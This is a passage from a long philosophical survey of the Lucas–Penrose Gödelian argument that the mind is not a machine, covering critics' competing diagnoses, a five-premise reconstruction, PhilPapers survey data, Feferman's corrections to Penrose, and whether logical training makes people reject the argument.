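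This resembles Penrose's contrast between computation and understanding, but De Toffoli and Duede are concerned with what a proof gives its human readers. By their standard, a proof should be clear and illuminating whether a person or a machine wrote it, so their view sets no limit on what computers can do. It also fits awkwardly with Penrose's explanation of why mathematicians accept proofs, since a formal proof consists entirely of simple steps that anyone with enough patience can check.

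If machines prove theorems without understanding them, the Lucas–Penrose argument is harder to defend, because it infers a difference between minds and machines from a difference in what they can prove. If a machine without understanding can prove everything that people can, then understanding does not give people access to the extra truth that the argument needs. Penrose can still insist that each consistent machine has a Gödel sentence that we can see to be true only through understanding, but he then has to explain how understanding lets us know that the machine is consistent.

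## If critics disagree about the error, do they agree that there is one?

Putnam, Benacerraf, McDermott and Avron all reject the Lucas–Penrose argument, each for a different reason. The argument may have several faults. Or critics may be surer that something is wrong than they are of any particular fault. That would be a weak position, because nobody has shown independently that the mind is a machine.

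### Who reports a consensus

Raatikainen reports a "wide consensus" that Gödelian arguments against mechanism fail in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Gödel's theorems. John Burgess, a philosopher of mathematics at Princeton, is more guarded. He writes in *On the outside looking in* (2010) that the consensus view of logicians "seems to be" that the argument is fallacious. Cheng claims only that most philosophers and logicians find versions of the argument "not fully convincing". The logician Roman Kossak edited *Humans, Machines, and Gödel*, a 2020 issue of the Polish journal Studia Semiotyczne, and writes in its preface that "the logic community" has rejected the argument after a thorough analysis.

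These are the judgements of people who know the literature, but none of the four gives a count, cites a survey, or defines exactly whose opinion matters. The judgements are also not fully independent, since Cheng and Raatikainen both contributed to the issue that Kossak edited.

Better evidence is that, as Avron observes, even Lucas and Penrose do not deny that almost every logician who has written about their arguments has rejected them. If many logicians had published in their favour, Lucas and Penrose would have had every reason to mention it. Lucas did claim support at first. In 1961 he wrote that almost every mathematical logician he had asked confessed to similar thoughts, but would not commit themselves until they had seen the whole argument set out and every objection met. Once the argument was in print, the published verdicts were against it.

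### Three collective responses

On three occasions a journal has gathered many responses to the argument. In December 1990 Behavioral and Brain Sciences published Penrose's summary of *The Emperor's New Mind* with commentaries by other researchers. Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research before he became an economist, counted 37 of them. In *Has Penrose Disproved A.I.?*, he found that most reviewers of the book praised it but disputed at least one of its main theses. He thought the few who agreed with Penrose had paid little attention to his specific arguments because they "always thought AI was bogus".

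Some of the 37 commentaries were about parts of the book other than the Gödelian argument. The neurophysiologist John Eccles wrote about the physics of the interaction between brain and mind, and Benjamin Libet wrote about time delays in conscious processes. Those who discussed Gödel attacked different points. Boolos denied that we can see that ZF is consistent. The Cambridge philosopher Jeremy Butterfield objected that mathematicians could have rigorous standards of proof even if the program behind their reasoning were too complicated for anyone to survey. Chalmers doubted that mathematicians share a single algorithm, since they disagree about some axioms of set theory, and concluded that "a fuzzy algorithm cannot be Godelized". Davis thought Penrose didn't need to explain why mathematicians agree about proofs, because checking a proof is mechanical once they agree on the axioms. The exchange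 went on for three more years, and Penrose (1993) answered a further round of comments in *An emperor still without mind*.

In 1995 the journal *Psyche* published nine commentaries on *Shadows of the Mind*, by writers including Feferman, Maudlin, the psychologist Bernard Baars and the AI pioneer John McCarthy. Calculemus' *Introduction to this Issue*, written for a later reprint, presents the exchange as a debate about AI, which fairly describes its range. *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman 1995) concentrated on the logic, and Penrose admitted that Feferman had correctly identified some inaccuracies in the book.

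Two of the nine, Chalmers and McDermott, agreed with Penrose that mathematicians do not use a knowably sound algorithm, but for incompatible reasons. Chalmers thought that a sound algorithm as complex as the brain might well be beyond our power to verify. McDermott thought that nobody in his right mind would suppose that mathematicians use a sound algorithm in the first place.

The 2020 issue of Studia Semiotyczne began with Krajewski's refutation of Lucas and Penrose, accompanied by eleven other articles. The editors had invited mathematicians and philosophers to respond to the refutation. Kossak wrote that not much could be added to the logical analysis, and only Krajewski, Cheng and Rucker concentrated on it. Rucker, in a two-page note, called the argument "a thoroughly dead horse". Avron, Raatikainen, Štěpán Holub and Albert Visser asked what "minds versus machines" means and how to formulate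 the question. Most of the remaining contributors took up narrower topics, such as whether a formal system can capture our concept of a natural number.

Editors chose the contributors to all three collections, and people commenting on someone else's work have a reason to find fault. The 2020 collection also started from a refutation. The collections therefore cannot show how common rejection is, and are more useful as a record of what critics object to.

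### Muller's puzzle

Burgess reported a consensus that their argument is fallacious, but he granted Lucas and Penrose at least that logicians do not all agree where exactly the fallacy lies. He counted at least three points at which a critic might attack the argument.

Muller (2006), a Dutch philosopher of physics, asked in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a message to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, whether any subscriber thought the argument could be made plausible and whether any paper had conclusively refuted it. He remembered Penrose making fun of how everybody disagreed with him while his critics also disagreed with one another. Muller doubted that the argument contained a simple fallacy that would end the debate once somebody pointed it out.

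The disagreement among critics reminded Muller of a 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics gives an incomplete description of the world. Most responses were critical, and Einstein remarked in a letter that the critics all disagreed about what was wrong. Muller added that the two cases might not be fully comparable.

The later history of the 1935 paper supports the comparison but also shows its limits. The paper assumed that measuring one particle cannot instantly affect a distant one. In 1964 John Bell proved that this assumption limits how strongly measurements on the two particles can be correlated, and experiments later found correlations beyond the limit. The critics had been right to resist the argument, but few had clearly identified the false premise. In the Gödel case, by contrast, Benacerraf separated the premises early,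 in 1967, and by the mid-1980s Reinhardt had proved which of them can be true together.

Raatikainen (2006), replying to Muller the next day, said the basic error is easy to state. The argument requires us to be able to see whether any given system is consistent, and he thought that "all the informed critics agree about this standard objection". He wrote that Lucas and Penrose had never really answered it and had only added "epicycles", the extra circles ancient astronomers used to patch their models of the heavens. He found these additions so unclear that critics could hardly be blamed for interpreting them differently. McCarthy (2006), also replying to Muller, complained that Penrose answered objections without giving references to them, which left Penrose free to word the objections as he pleased.

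Raatikainen is right about Lucas's 1961 argument. Boolos, Chalmers, Rucker and Krajewski all make the standard objection to it or to a closely related argument. Raatikainen's answer works less well for the second argument, which Penrose designed to avoid that objection. Logicians needed several papers to work out the error in it, and they still describe that error differently.

### The argument in five premises

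Some of the disagreement disappears once the argument's assumptions are written out separately:

1. There is a definite set of arithmetical sentences that the human mind, suitably idealised, can prove.
2. If the mind is a machine, these sentences are exactly the arithmetical theorems of some formal system F.
3. F is sound.
4. We can know that F is sound.
5. We can know which system F is, with its axioms written out.

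If all five are true, the mind is not a machine. If it were, we could write down G(F) and know that it is true, so F would have to prove its own Gödel sentence, which no consistent system does.

Premise 4 implies premise 3, since nobody can know something false. Listing them separately distinguishes critics who think F would be unsound from critics who think we could not establish its soundness.

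| Critic | Premise rejected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Avron | 1 | People have no definite set of provable sentences |
| Chalmers (1990) | 1 | Mathematicians disagree about axioms, so they share no exact algorithm |
| Putnam (1995) | 2 | A program that revises its output escapes the theorem |
| Turing, McDermott | 3 | An intelligent machine, like a person, may make mistakes |
| Putnam (1960), Boolos, Raatikainen, Krajewski | 4 | Gödel's theorem does not tell us that F is consistent |
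| Butterfield | 4 | The program may be too complex for anyone to check |
| Chalmers (1995), McCullough | 4, in Penrose's second argument | Certainty of one's own soundness leads to contradiction |
| Koellner, Stern | 4, in Penrose's second argument | The principles about truth and proof do not hold without restriction |
| Benacerraf | 5 | I may be a machine and be unable to prove which one |

Raatikainen's claim that critics agree looks more plausible given the table. Premise 4 has the most critics, and anyone who rejects premise 3 must also reject premise 4. But Avron's doubt about premise 1 and Benacerraf's about premise 5 are objections of a different kind.

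The table has no row for the AI researcher Alan Bundy, who did not reject any single premise. In *On the Nature of Mathematical Judgement*, Bundy (1990) argues that Penrose uses "the procedure for forming mathematical judgements" ambiguously, and that the argument fails once the ambiguity is resolved. If an expression changes meaning during an argument, each premise can be true under some meaning of the expression even though no single meaning makes them all true.

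### When different diagnoses support one another

Putnam's and Benacerraf's diagnoses support each other because both can be true. We may be unable to prove that a given system is consistent, and also unable to find out which system matches us. A defender of the argument who answered Putnam would still have to answer Benacerraf.

Some of the critics' diagnoses conflict. McDermott expects F to contain errors, while Raatikainen is willing to treat it as error-free and objects only that we could not recognise that it is. If Avron is right, there is no exact F for either of them to describe.

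Even so, someone can be fairly confident that premise 4 is false while thinking each explanation of why it is false more likely wrong than right. Suppose she thinks there is a 35% chance that F would be unsound, and a 45% chance that it would be sound without our being able to know it. These can't both be true, so she should put the chance that premise 4 is false at 35% + 45% = 80%.

Disagreement among the critics becomes a problem if their objections defeat one another. If Avron had a good argument against Benacerraf's diagnosis, and Benacerraf had an equally good one against Avron's, a reader might have no diagnosis to rely on. This would not matter for Zeno's argument, because anyone can watch Achilles pass the tortoise, so we know the argument fails. Since nobody can watch a machine match the idealised mathematician, critics of Lucas and Penrose need at least one objection that survives,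 or some other proof that the argument cannot work.

The consistency proofs of Reinhardt and Carlson show that the axioms about the idealised mathematician cannot by themselves refute mechanism, whichever step of the argument a critic blames.

### Five likely premises can make an unlikely argument

Critics can also agree that an argument fails without being able to say which premise is false. Imagine a reader who finds every one of the five premises plausible. She gives premise 1 a probability of 80%, and she gives each later premise 80% on the supposition that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all of them are true falls as the list goes on:

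- premise 1 alone: 80%
- premises 1 and 2: 64%
- premises 1 to 3: about 51%
- premises 1 to 4: about 41%
- all five: about 33%

She should therefore put the chance that the argument has a false premise at about two in three, even though she thinks each premise, taken alone, is probably true. Five logicians in her position might each name a different premise as the weakest, and all five would be right to reject the argument.

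The numbers are invented, and most critics would put premise 4 far below 80%. The mind might also not be a machine for reasons unrelated to Gödel, so the probability that it is not a machine may be higher than 33%. Multiplying probabilities is not an objection to long arguments in general, because splitting a premise into ten smaller ones does not make it more doubtful.

The five premises together imply that the mind is not a machine. By the same arithmetic, someone who is already 90% confident in mechanism can give the five together a probability of at most 10%, before finding anything wrong with any of them. Some critics' rejections may therefore express little more than a prior belief in mechanism. Such a belief cannot explain Gödel's view, since he thought that the mind is not a machine and still denied that his theorem alone proves it.

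### The defenders

Lucas and Penrose have been the main defenders of their own argument. Penrose once wrote that none of his critics seemed to have grasped the full significance of the Gödelian argument, and he blamed himself for not explaining it more clearly. Lucas thought this too charitable. He replied that most critics had not read the expositions carefully, and were refuting arguments that neither man had made or raising objections that both had already considered.

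Others have given partial support. The philosopher John Searle defended Penrose against some of his critics. According to Gherab (2022), in *Mentes contra máquinas*, a sympathetic Spanish review of the debate, Searle agreed that Penrose needs only to suppose that he is F, not know it. But Searle also pointed out that even if our knowledge of Gödel sentences doesn't come from a theorem-proving algorithm, it might come from algorithms of another kind. This amounts to doubting premise 2. Crispin Wright endorsed related ideas from the standpoint of intuitionism, a philosophy of mathematics that ties truth to provability, and Michael Detlefsen criticised him for it.

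In 1962 C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which seems to put Lucas in the same position as the machine. J. E. Martin and K. H. Engleman defended Lucas against this objection, arguing that he can understand how the sentence traps him and so recognise that it is true, even though he cannot assert it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Whiteley's sentence among the main objections to Lucas, though its entry is friendlier to the argument than the Stanford Encyclopedia's.

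Bhupinder Singh Anand, an independent scholar in Mumbai, defends Lucas and Penrose even though he calls most of the reasoned critiques of their argument "unassailable". In *Why we shouldn't fault Lucas and Penrose*, Anand (2006) asks why two reasonable men remained unconvinced by these critiques. He answers that Lucas and Penrose trusted the standard textbooks, which appeal to an intuitive notion of arithmetical truth that nobody can verify. Anand (2007) published a second part in *The Reasoner*.

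Anand defends Lucas and Penrose more than their argument, and his proposed remedy is worse than the problem it is meant to fix. He wants to replace intuitive truth with a notion defined by what a system proves, and he concludes that we cannot assume that PA stays consistent when we add the negation of its Gödel sentence. But the enlarged system is consistent if PA is, as Gödel pointed out. Logicians who reject the Lucas–Penrose argument would agree about that with those who might wish to rescue it.

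## Does knowing more logic make someone less likely to accept the argument?

Nobody seems to have polled logicians, or anyone else, on the Lucas–Penrose argument. The main evidence is what people have published, and almost all the logicians who have written about the argument reject it. That does not show that learning logic turns people against it. Logicians may have disliked the conclusion before they studied the proof, and people who accept the argument may have had less reason to write.

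### What surveys of philosophers asked

David Bourget and David Chalmers, who has also written about Penrose, surveyed philosophers in 2009 and 2020 for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. The 2009 survey had thirty questions (PhilPapers, *The Survey questions*), and the 2020 survey had a hundred, including the same thirty (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). No question in either survey mentions Gödel, Lucas or Penrose, or asks whether a machine could do everything a mathematician does.

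Some questions come close. In 2020 the survey went to 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed it. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the following figures, which count everyone who accepted a view or leaned towards it:

| Question | Answers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 52%, no 32% | 1,733 |
| Does the Chinese room understand Chinese? | Yes 18%, no 67% | 1,031 |
| Is functionalism the right view of consciousness? | Yes 33% | 1,020 |
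| Are any current AI systems conscious? | Yes 3%, no 82% | 1,092 |
| Will any future AI systems be conscious? | Yes 39%, no 27% | 1,092 |

The Chinese room is John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. "Current" AI systems are those of 2020.

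These questions are poor substitutes for the missing one. Lucas and Penrose attack a thesis about what a machine could prove, whereas the Chinese room question is about understanding. Someone can say that the room understands nothing and still grant, as Searle's example assumes, that it gives every answer a Chinese speaker would give. The problem with the physicalism question is that the argument's two main defenders could answer it differently. As Avron points out, Lucas took his argument to refute the idea that the brain and the laws of physics account for the mind, whereas Penrose claims to refute only the idea that computation does, and he looks to physics for the explanation. Even answers to a question directly about mechanism would show only what people think of the conclusion, not of the argument.

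The survey also measured correlations between specialisms and answers, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Three of the strongest correlations involve specialists in logic, who favour formal methods in philosophy (0.20), prefer Wittgenstein's early work to his late work (0.14), and tend to deny that everything has a sufficient reason (−0.14). None of the three concerns minds or machines. Specialists in the philosophy of cognitive science, by contrast, are likelier than others to be physicalists (0.21) and to say that the Chinese room understands (0.13). Logicians could have a weaker tendency that isn't among the strongest correlations, but the survey gives no sign that they are unusually inclined to believe that machines can think.

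A direct poll of all philosophers might not help much either. When the 2020 survey asked whether the continuum hypothesis, a famous open question in set theory, has a definite truth value, 632 of the 1,110 people asked skipped the question or said they did not know enough about it. Many of those 632 would presumably have to judge the Lucas–Penrose argument by what they had heard about it.

### Experts who doubt mechanism and still reject the proof

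Logicians who think the mind is a machine have a reason to reject the argument before reading it, so the verdicts of logicians who think it is not a machine are better evidence of how logical training affects judgments of it.

Feferman, a logician at Stanford, wrote that he was convinced of the "extreme implausibility" of a computational model of the mind, but that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction. His own reason had little to do with Gödel. He thought it ridiculous to suppose that mathematicians find a proof by generating every proof in a system until one ends in the right sentence. They use insight, inspiration and rules of thumb, and only checking the finished proof is mechanical. This is a weaker reason for doubting mechanism now than it was in 1995, because the language models that helped produce the proofs of 2026 do not search blindly through all possible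 proofs either, but his objection to Penrose's argument is unaffected.

Hilary Putnam rejected the Gödelian argument both before and after he changed his mind about mechanism. In the 1960s he proposed that mental states are like the states of a Turing machine, and he was the first to make the standard objection to the argument. By 1988, in *Representation and Reality*, he had given up the computational theory he had founded. *Shadows of the Mind* also opposed that theory, but when it appeared a few years later, Putnam called its publication "a sad episode in our current intellectual life" and made much the same objection as in 1960. He did use Gödel's theorem in his later work, but to argue that if some program described our ideal standards of reasoning, we could not use those standards to establish that it did. Like Benacerraf's result, this is compatible with the existence of such a program.

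Selmer Bringsjord, who works on both logic and AI, has argued for decades that people are more than computers. In 2000 he and Hong Xiao nevertheless argued, in *A Refutation of Penrose's Gödelian Case Against Artificial Intelligence*, that Penrose's reasoning, once formalised, begs the question, equivocates or commits an elementary fallacy. Bringsjord later offered his own argument for the same conclusion, based on the busy beaver problem, which asks for the largest number of marks that a Turing machine with a given number of states can print before it halts. No program can solve it for every number of states, and Bringsjord and his colleagues argued that people can keep making progress on it indefinitely.

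The table lists these people alongside Gödel, whose view came up in the discussion of his disjunction, and others whose opinions on both questions are on record.

| Person | Training | Is the mind a machine? | Does the Gödelian argument show that it is not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas | Philosophy, with a year of mathematics and logic at Princeton | No | Yes |
| Penrose | Mathematics and physics | No | Yes |
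| Crispin Wright | Philosophy of logic and mathematics | No, for an intuitionist | A version does, given intuitionism |
| Gödel | Logic | No | Not without a further premise |
| Feferman | Logic | Extremely implausible | No |
| Putnam, from the 1980s | Logic and philosophy | No | No |
| Bringsjord | Philosophy, logic and AI | No | Not in Penrose's version |
| Searle | Philosophy | Running a program is not enough for a mind | No |
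| Boolos | Logic | Unclear what the question means | No |
| Avron | Logic | Too vague to answer | No |
| Turing | Logic | Expected machines to think | No |
| Chalmers | Mathematics, then philosophy | Defends the possibility of AI | No |
| McDermott | Computer science | Yes | No |

The table lists well-known people who took a position, not a random sample, so its proportions are meaningless. It is useful for comparing people who all doubt mechanism. Of these, Lucas and Penrose accept the argument, while Gödel, Feferman, Putnam and Bringsjord, who all did professional work in logic, do not accept it as a proof. A preference for mechanism cannot explain why those four were unpersuaded.

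Not all critics of the argument are logicians, as Searle's row shows. McDermott is an AI researcher, and several others came to the subject from philosophy or physics. The published record therefore suggests only that very few people with a career in logic have defended the argument, not that rejection is rare among people without training in logic.

Wright comes closest to being an exception. Hipólito (2014) groups him with Lucas and Penrose as holding that Gödel's theorems imply "without qualifications" that the mind surpasses every finite machine. But Wright's intuitionism is a large qualification. By the reasoning behind Gödel's disjunction, a machine that matched us would have a true Gödel sentence that nobody could prove. An intuitionist does not allow truths that nobody could prove, so must deny that such a machine exists.

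This reasoning is valid, and it avoids the question of how anybody knows that the machine is consistent. It depends on the claim that truth requires provability, which rules out the second half of Gödel's disjunction in advance. Most philosophers do not accept that claim. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 15% of the 600 people who answered a question on the foundations of mathematics favoured intuitionism or another constructivist view. So an expert can accept a Gödelian argument, but in this case he did so by adding a premise that Lucas and Penrose do not use.

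### What a specialist found in Penrose's book

Knowledge of logic can help a reader find mistakes in Penrose's work. In his review of *Shadows of the Mind*, Feferman went through the chapter on Gödel's theorem page by page and listed the errors.

Penrose considered the correction about omega-consistency the most significant of these. A system lacks omega-consistency if it proves that some number has a property but also proves, for each particular number, that it does not have that property. Penrose had stated that Ω(F), his notation for the claim that F is omega-consistent, is a P-sentence, and Feferman pointed out that it is not. The claim that F is consistent is a P-sentence, because a search through F's proofs would eventually find any contradiction. But a violation of omega-consistency involves infinitely many theorems, one for each number, so no search can finish checking them.

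Let R be a property that a machine can check. A P-sentence has the form "for every x, R(x)". The claim that F is omega-consistent has the more complicated form "for every x there is a y such that, for every z, R(x, y, z)".

This could have damaged Penrose's second argument. His imaginary robots vouch only for P-sentences, a restriction Penrose relied on to avoid paradox. Yet in the first printings they vouched for Ω(F), which is not a P-sentence. Penrose conceded the mistake, which two other people had already pointed out to him. He said he had believed that the sentence in Gödel's original theorem was equivalent to the system's omega-consistency, when the sentence only follows from omega-consistency. Later printings use the ordinary Gödel sentence G(F), which is a P-sentence, and Penrose maintained that no essential argument changed. Feferman agreed that the errors did not by themselves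 undermine the case, but he thought it had other faults.

Another correction concerns the practice of adding a system's Gödel sentence to it as a new axiom. Penrose wrote that if F is consistent, then F with G(F) added is consistent too. This sounds harmless, since G(F) is true whenever F is consistent. Feferman gave a counterexample:

1. Let F be PA with the negation of G(PA) added as an axiom. F is consistent, because PA does not prove G(PA).
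2. The new axiom is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", so F proves that PA is inconsistent.
3. Now add G(F) to F. This sentence is equivalent to "F is consistent".
4. Since F contains PA, the consistency of F implies the consistency of PA. The enlarged system therefore proves that PA is consistent.
5. It also still proves that PA is inconsistent, so it contradicts itself.

Adding a truth to a consistent system can produce a contradiction if the system already contains a falsehood that the truth contradicts. Someone who repeatedly extends a system by adding Gödel sentences therefore needs to know more about the original system than that it is consistent. PA meets this further requirement because its axioms are true, but for a system proposed as a model of the mind, it would have to be established in addition to consistency.

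Feferman also noticed that Penrose used "sound" in two senses. In some places a sound system was one that proves no false P-sentences, and in others it was one that proves no false sentences of any kind. Penrose agreed that he should have been more careful and called the issue "quite an important" one, but said that the weaker sense was enough for his Gödelian arguments. The issue matters more than their exchange suggests, because Penrose's second argument fails on both readings. On the weaker reading, the conditional it needs is not a P-sentence, and on the stronger reading, the argument runs into paradox. Feferman did not apply the ambiguity to that argument.

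Feferman drew on results that few other critics knew. Penrose had argued that we can know a system to be sound only by understanding what it is about and seeing that its axioms are true. He tied this to Platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist independently of us. But logicians can also gain confidence in a system F by showing that it is consistent if some other system is, which helps when they have better reasons to trust the other system. Feferman reported that most everyday mathematics fits into fairly weak systems, and that all the mathematics used in science seems to fit into a system that is consistent if PA is. A mathematician who trusts ordinary mathematics therefore need not rely on a direct insight into infinite sets.

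Feferman also corrected Penrose's account of other people's opinions. Penrose had cited Paul Cohen as a true Platonist, someone who believes that set theory describes an independent reality. Cohen had proved that the usual axioms of set theory cannot settle the continuum hypothesis. Feferman found that Cohen had told a conference in 1967 that he had chosen the formalist position, which treats set theory as a system of rules and does not assume that it describes such a reality. He also found a lecture from the 1930s in which Gödel, usually regarded as the model Platonist, said that this kind of Platonism "cannot satisfy any critical mind".

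Penrose answered the general charge of careless scholarship by explaining that he picks up key points from other people, mostly thinks alone, and returns to the literature late, so his errors tend to come from second-hand information. He had worked out the main arguments of the disputed chapter himself, and he asked readers to judge them on their merits. That request is fair, and critics have since met it. A list of his slips should therefore count for little beside the analysis of the argument itself.

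### Do such arguments persuade only believers?

Avron calls the Gödelian arguments "proofs for the believers". He compares them to the classical proofs of the existence of God and claims that the only people who ever accepted them already believed the conclusion for other reasons. He adds that Lucas and Penrose should have recognised the problem by their own standards. Penrose held that a correct proof convinces every mathematician who fully grasps it, and by that test logicians' rejection of the arguments shows that they are not mathematical proofs.

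The test does not apply to everything Penrose wrote. In 1989 he said his argument fell short of a mathematical proof, so he could allow that competent people would resist it. The test applies better to his second argument, which is supposed to derive a contradiction step by step.

Other critics have also had the impression that nobody can settle the dispute. In a 2006 discussion that Muller began on a logicians' mailing list, a defender named Lindauer objected that it was uninteresting to say that we may be machines but can never find out which ones. One critic was amazed that a supposedly logical argument had turned into a complaint that the alternative was uninteresting. He advised others to drop a "fruitless discussion between believers and non-believers" unless they had something new to say.

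Penrose's own history seems to contradict Avron. Lectures by the logician Steen at Cambridge turned him away from a view close to what people now call strong AI. He was then a first-year graduate student in algebraic geometry and attended the lectures for general education. He insisted that he had not been looking for support for a mystical belief, saying that nobody could have been a more "rationalistic atheistic anti-mystic".

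If this is accurate, Avron's "never" is too strong. Penrose was recalling events from more than forty years earlier, and he qualified some of the details, but he had no obvious reason to invent a youthful sympathy for the view that the mind is a machine. Some other readers have told him they find the simple form of the argument very persuasive, though he does not say what they believed beforehand.

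One detail of the story still partly supports Avron's point. Before the course, Penrose had heard vaguely of Gödel's theorem and feared that it showed some mathematical truths to be beyond human reason. He was "enormously gratified" to learn that it did not. The theorem does not rule out such limits either, but someone who strongly expects human reason to have none has the premise Gödel needed to conclude that the mind is more than a machine. Penrose did not believe this conclusion when he came to the lectures, but he seems to have hoped that the premise was true.

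Penrose's case also complicates the idea that learning logic reduces belief in the argument. Nobody can find the argument convincing without first learning something about formal systems, and for him one course was enough. The argument also attracted Emil Post, who wrote the inference down before rejecting it, and the logicians who admitted to similar thoughts when Lucas asked them. A moderate knowledge of logic may make the argument attractive, and closer study of the role of "if F is consistent" in the theorem may then make it less so. The published record fits this pattern but is too thin to establish it, because almost nobody has described coming to reject the argument after accepting it.

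### Other explanations of the logicians' verdict

Selective publication could make opinion look more one-sided than it is. Suppose 1,000 logicians had studied the argument, and half accepted it and half rejected it. If one in ten critics published an objection and one in a hundred supporters published a defence, there would be 50 papers against the argument and 5 in favour. This bias is plausible because an objection is usually easier to publish than agreement.

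There are reasons to doubt that it has happened on this scale. A logician who could defend a proof that the mind is not a machine would have a far more exciting paper than one more refutation. Some critics also don't publish their views. Avron hesitated to contribute to the 2020 collection on the argument because he thought practically everything worth saying about it had already appeared. He contributed partly because he had something to say about Gödel's disjunction. Logicians who think the matter closed and have nothing similar to add are missing from the literature too.

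The second possibility is that logic attracts people who are already inclined to reject the argument. This kind of selection may have strong effects elsewhere in philosophy. In the 2020 survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion endorsed theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Studying arguments for the existence of God might produce some of that gap, but believers also have more reason to take up the subject. If logic attracted mechanists in the same way, logicians should stand out on questions such as whether the mind is physical, but specializing in logic is not among the strongest correlations the survey reports for those questions.

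A smaller study points the other way. It surveyed 314 professional philosophers using the PhilPapers questions and psychological measures, and found that those more interested in numbers were more likely to be physicalists. Being interested in numbers isn't the same as being trained in logic, and a physicalist can reject mechanism, as Penrose does. Still, the finding makes it reasonable to suspect that mathematically minded philosophers come to the argument with some bias against its conclusion.

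Prior beliefs can also influence people after they have chosen their subject. Penrose complained that his critics assumed any argument against computationalism must contain a flaw, then went looking for it. He cited Chalmers, who had announced a search for the deepest flaw. Feferman partly agreed, predicting that people sympathetic to computationalism would find quick reasons to dismiss the argument without working through it. John McCarthy, in the exchange that Muller started, described his review of Penrose's first book as written from the standpoint of an AI researcher. Philosophers also do not seem to change their minds much. Among those who answered the PhilPapers survey in both 2009 and 2020, support for physicalism fell only from 61% to 59%, though this net figure could hide individual changes in both directions.

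Prior belief explains a hasty rejection well. It explains less well why Feferman, who shared Penrose's opinion of computational models, found nothing in the argument to support that opinion, or why Bringsjord wrote a refutation and then tried to build a replacement. It also cannot explain the content of the objections. Feferman's counterexample is correct regardless of what he hoped about the mind, and anyone who knows the definitions can check it.

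A better test would be to ask students about the argument before and after a course on the incompleteness theorems, and compare them with students taking another mathematics course. Researchers would have to ask separately whether the mind is a machine and whether Gödel's theorem proves that it is not. If learning logic helps people see a fault in the argument, the second answer should change even among students whose first answer stays the same.

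## Could critics fail to see the argument because they are machines?

If the Lucas–Penrose argument is sound, its supporters have to explain why so many logicians reject it. One possible explanation is that the critics are machines. On this view, recognising that a Gödel sentence is true takes an ability that no machine has, so a machine would keep finding fault with a sound argument. Neither Lucas nor Penrose seems to have made this charge seriously in print, though each wrote something that resembles it.

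### Where the charge comes from

Penrose's remark is in a footnote to the last chapter of *The Emperor's New Mind*, which Avron quotes in full. Penrose is answering readers who point out that mathematicians disagree. He replies that they disagree only about esoteric questions concerning very large sets, which do not matter for arithmetic. He also says he will ignore the "very dogmatic Godel-immune formalist", who claims not to recognise that there is such a thing as mathematical truth and who apparently lacks the "truth-divining quality that the discussion is all about!"

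Penrose does not conclude that formalists are computers, though his view that computers cannot recognise mathematical truth comes close to implying it. The exclamation mark suggests that he is joking. He is also targeting only formalists, who treat mathematics as the manipulation of symbols according to rules, whereas few critics of the argument deny that statements of arithmetic are true or false.

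Edward Nelson, a formalist mathematician at Princeton, objected to the remark. In *Mathematics and the Mind*, he wrote that Penrose was openly ignoring the formalists and tacitly ignoring the intuitionists, and so dismissing two of the twentieth century's greatest mathematicians, David Hilbert and L. E. J. Brouwer. Nelson stated Gödel's theorem correctly and said that nobody disputes it, but he did not accept that mathematicians can see, without proof, that PA is consistent. In 2011 he announced a proof that PA is inconsistent, then withdrew it within days when Terence Tao found a mistake. So Nelson could follow a correct argument even when it went against his hopes.

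Lucas came closest to calling his critics machines in a 1996 talk, published in *The Gödelian Argument* (Lucas 2003). He described a way of arguing that "commends itself to those possessed of minds" and added that mechanists who will accept only rule-governed inferences "cannot be made to see" that the Gödelian argument applies to every machine. Although this could suggest that anyone who remains unpersuaded has no mind, Lucas blamed the mechanists' standard of proof and their "obduracy", and wrote that they may "refuse" to see the general case. People can change their standard of proof, and Lucas evidently thought that mechanists should.

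Lucas's other papers suggest the same. In 1968 he hoped that the mechanist, "as a man, will see that he can do better". In 1990 he expected his argument to persuade any mechanist who was reasonable and not "hide-bound". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, D. Coder objected in 1969 that many people cannot understand Gödel's theorem, so Lucas had shown at most that a handful of competent logicians are not machines. Lucas rejected the idea that other people might be machines, answering that it is merely more obvious that the logicians are not.

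The explicit versions of this suggestion are jokes. Avron remarks that if Feferman's analysis of a certain part of mathematics is right, then his own mathematical mind is equivalent to a Turing machine. He writes that he does not feel insulted, but he finds it hard to accept that he is a Turing machine while Lucas and Penrose are not, and he wonders whether this "very human feeling" shows that he isn't one. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a similar joke about consciousness in 1995, suggesting that one can recognise a zombie, a being that behaves like a person but has no experiences, by its philosophical opinions. He named the philosopher Daniel Dennett as an example.

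### Did critics read carelessly or assume a flaw?

Lucas's serious explanation of the criticism is that most critics had not read him or Penrose carefully, and some of his examples are fair. For instance, R. W. Kentridge objected in 1990 that the reasoning shows only that we can do better than one particular algorithm, and that a modified algorithm would do as well as we do. But Lucas had only ever claimed to differ from each machine a mechanist might say he was.

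Lucas also complained that Putnam's review of *Shadows of the Mind* ignored his reply to the objection about consistency. Putnam may have been unfair there, but he knew the argument well. Lucas recalls that Putnam first made the objection in a bar in Princeton, when Lucas put the argument to him. In a discussion at MIT in October 1967, Putnam broke the argument into five steps and identified the one he thought invalid. Lucas printed all five steps in his next paper and tried to repair them.

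Other critics also engaged closely with the argument. The philosopher David Lewis considered what he called Lucas arithmetic, which extends PA with the truths that Lucas's reasoning yields. Lewis agreed that a person who could produce all of it would not be a machine, but he saw no reason to think that Lucas could always tell whether a sentence belongs to it. Lucas replied that he needs only one truth that the machine cannot produce. He is right, but he still has to know that the machine is consistent before he can assert that truth. Krajewski argued in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines* (1988) that Lucas begs the question, and he published a long refutation in 2020. Koellner constructed the theory DTK largely to find out whether Penrose's second argument could work.

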